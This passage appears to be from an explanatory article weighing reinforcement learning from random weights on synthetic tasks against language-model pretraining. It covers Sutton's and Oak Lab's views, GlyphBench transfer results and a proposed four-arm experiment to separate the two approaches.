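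Sutton also says there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and calls language models an "amazing scientific breakthrough". He estimates that skilled use of language makes up about a fifth or a quarter of intelligence, and complains that the industry treats it as all of it.

The podcast comes from Sequoia, which has a financial interest in the subject because it has invested in both Oak Lab and Ineffable. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* (2026) reports the Oak Lab investment.

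| Proposal | Starting point | Place of human text | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | RL from random weights on synthetic tasks | After the reasoning stage, and in an external memory | Go on a small board, and fine-tuning of a pretrained model |
| Ineffable Intelligence | RL from random weights in an environment | None, according to its investors | None found |
| Oak Lab | New algorithms that never stop learning | Acceptable as prior knowledge | Tests of an update rule, not on language |

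These groups also disagree about synthetic data. Han and colleagues rely on synthetic tasks, while Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". He argues that the world is far more complex than any program people can write to imitate it, so a model that learns from such a program learns a small, inaccurate version of the world. In the podcast, Huang objected that several self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed answered that their engineers have to keep correcting the simulators, and that an agent should learn its own simulator from experience.

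That criticism is weaker for logic and mathematics, where a short program can specify the rules exactly. It applies more to the later step in Han and colleagues' plan, when the model has to apply its skills to messy problems that people describe in words.

### The case for pretraining first

The main argument for pretraining is that it provides coverage with less compute than RL from scratch, which has to search for each early success.

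*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) shows the difference in a small grid world without language. Besides moving, some agents could output two extra symbols, "A" and "B". These were meant to let a pretrained transformer call up skills it already had, much as a written step of reasoning does in a language model. The reward was sparse, and agents that started from random weights could not learn the harder task, with or without the symbols. A curriculum might have helped them, and Han and colleagues would presumably use one, but people would then have to design a series of tasks leading to the skill, which training on text doesn't require.

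People also learn a great deal from one another. Alfred Lin of Sequoia told Sutton and Javed that school had given him 10,000 years of knowledge much faster than experience could have. Javed agreed that an agent's experience should include exposure to human culture. On that view, reading is a kind of experience, and the two sides are much closer.

According to The Decoder, many people at Anthropic and OpenAI still back language models, as does Adam Brown of DeepMind, who defended the models' prospects in a discussion with Yann LeCun. Researchers who hold this view can still use reward in training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to solve far more competition problems through RL, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues go further by using reward in pretraining itself, with human text as the target.

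Much of this case concerns how learning starts, but Han and colleagues mainly claim that networks trained from random weights would eventually reason better. Evidence that these networks learn slowly does not refute that claim. Still, training them that far would have to be affordable, and so far the only direct evidence that they would end up better comes from a board game with a penalty on one side.

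### Do skills from games carry over?

The most relevant recent experiment on transfer is in *GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of games for training language models with RL. One policy trained on 100 tasks with different rules, and its average return on new instances of those tasks rose from 0.012 to 0.319 within 100 updates.

The researchers also tested whether training on games improved performance on 31 other reasoning tasks. It improved several forms of reasoning, and by more than RL on maths or code did. This supports one of Han and colleagues' central ideas, that games can teach skills useful elsewhere.

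The result from training on games doesn't support starting without text. A network with random weights could not learn to read and answer written reasoning problems from so little training on games, so the policies were almost certainly language models already. Such a model can describe a game in words and apply the same words to another problem. In Han and colleagues' proposal, the network would learn the game first, without words to describe it. Whether the network could still use that skill after getting a new vocabulary remains untested.

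### An experiment that could divide the two sides

A fair test would give four networks the same design and vary what happens before they train on text. Three would use the same total compute. The fourth would use less, because it would skip the synthetic stage without getting extra text to compensate. All four would then learn by next-token prediction and finish with the same RL on problems in English, without a KL penalty.

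| Before training on text | Purpose of the comparison |
|---|---|
| RL from random weights on synthetic tasks | Tests Han and colleagues' proposal |
| Nothing, with the saved compute spent on more text | Tests ordinary pretraining |
| Next-token prediction on solved examples of the same tasks | Separates the effect of reward from the effect of the tasks |
| Nothing, with no extra text | Shows whether the synthetic stage contributes anything at all |

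This would be feasible at the scale of Bansal and colleagues' study, which pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. Generating a token and then learning from it takes about four-thirds as much compute as learning from an existing one. If the synthetic stage got a tenth of the study's pretraining compute, the network could therefore write about 3.75 billion tokens, or 38 million rollouts of 100 tokens each. A random network would need to solve the easiest tasks far more often than once in 38 million attempts, which is realistic with ten symbols and short answers but not with 40,000 symbols.

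The final problems should include kinds that appear in neither the text nor the games. The researchers would have to measure both pass@k and single-attempt accuracy. They would also need to train each network with several random seeds, since Bansal and colleagues found that RL after little pretraining can succeed with one seed and fail with another.

If Han and colleagues are right, the network that began with reward will eventually solve unfamiliar problems that the text-only network never solves, however long the final RL lasts. If the text-only network catches up, pretraining did not permanently limit it. If the network that studied solved examples does as well as the one that began with reward, the benefit came from the synthetic tasks, and next-token prediction on solved examples could teach them without the search.
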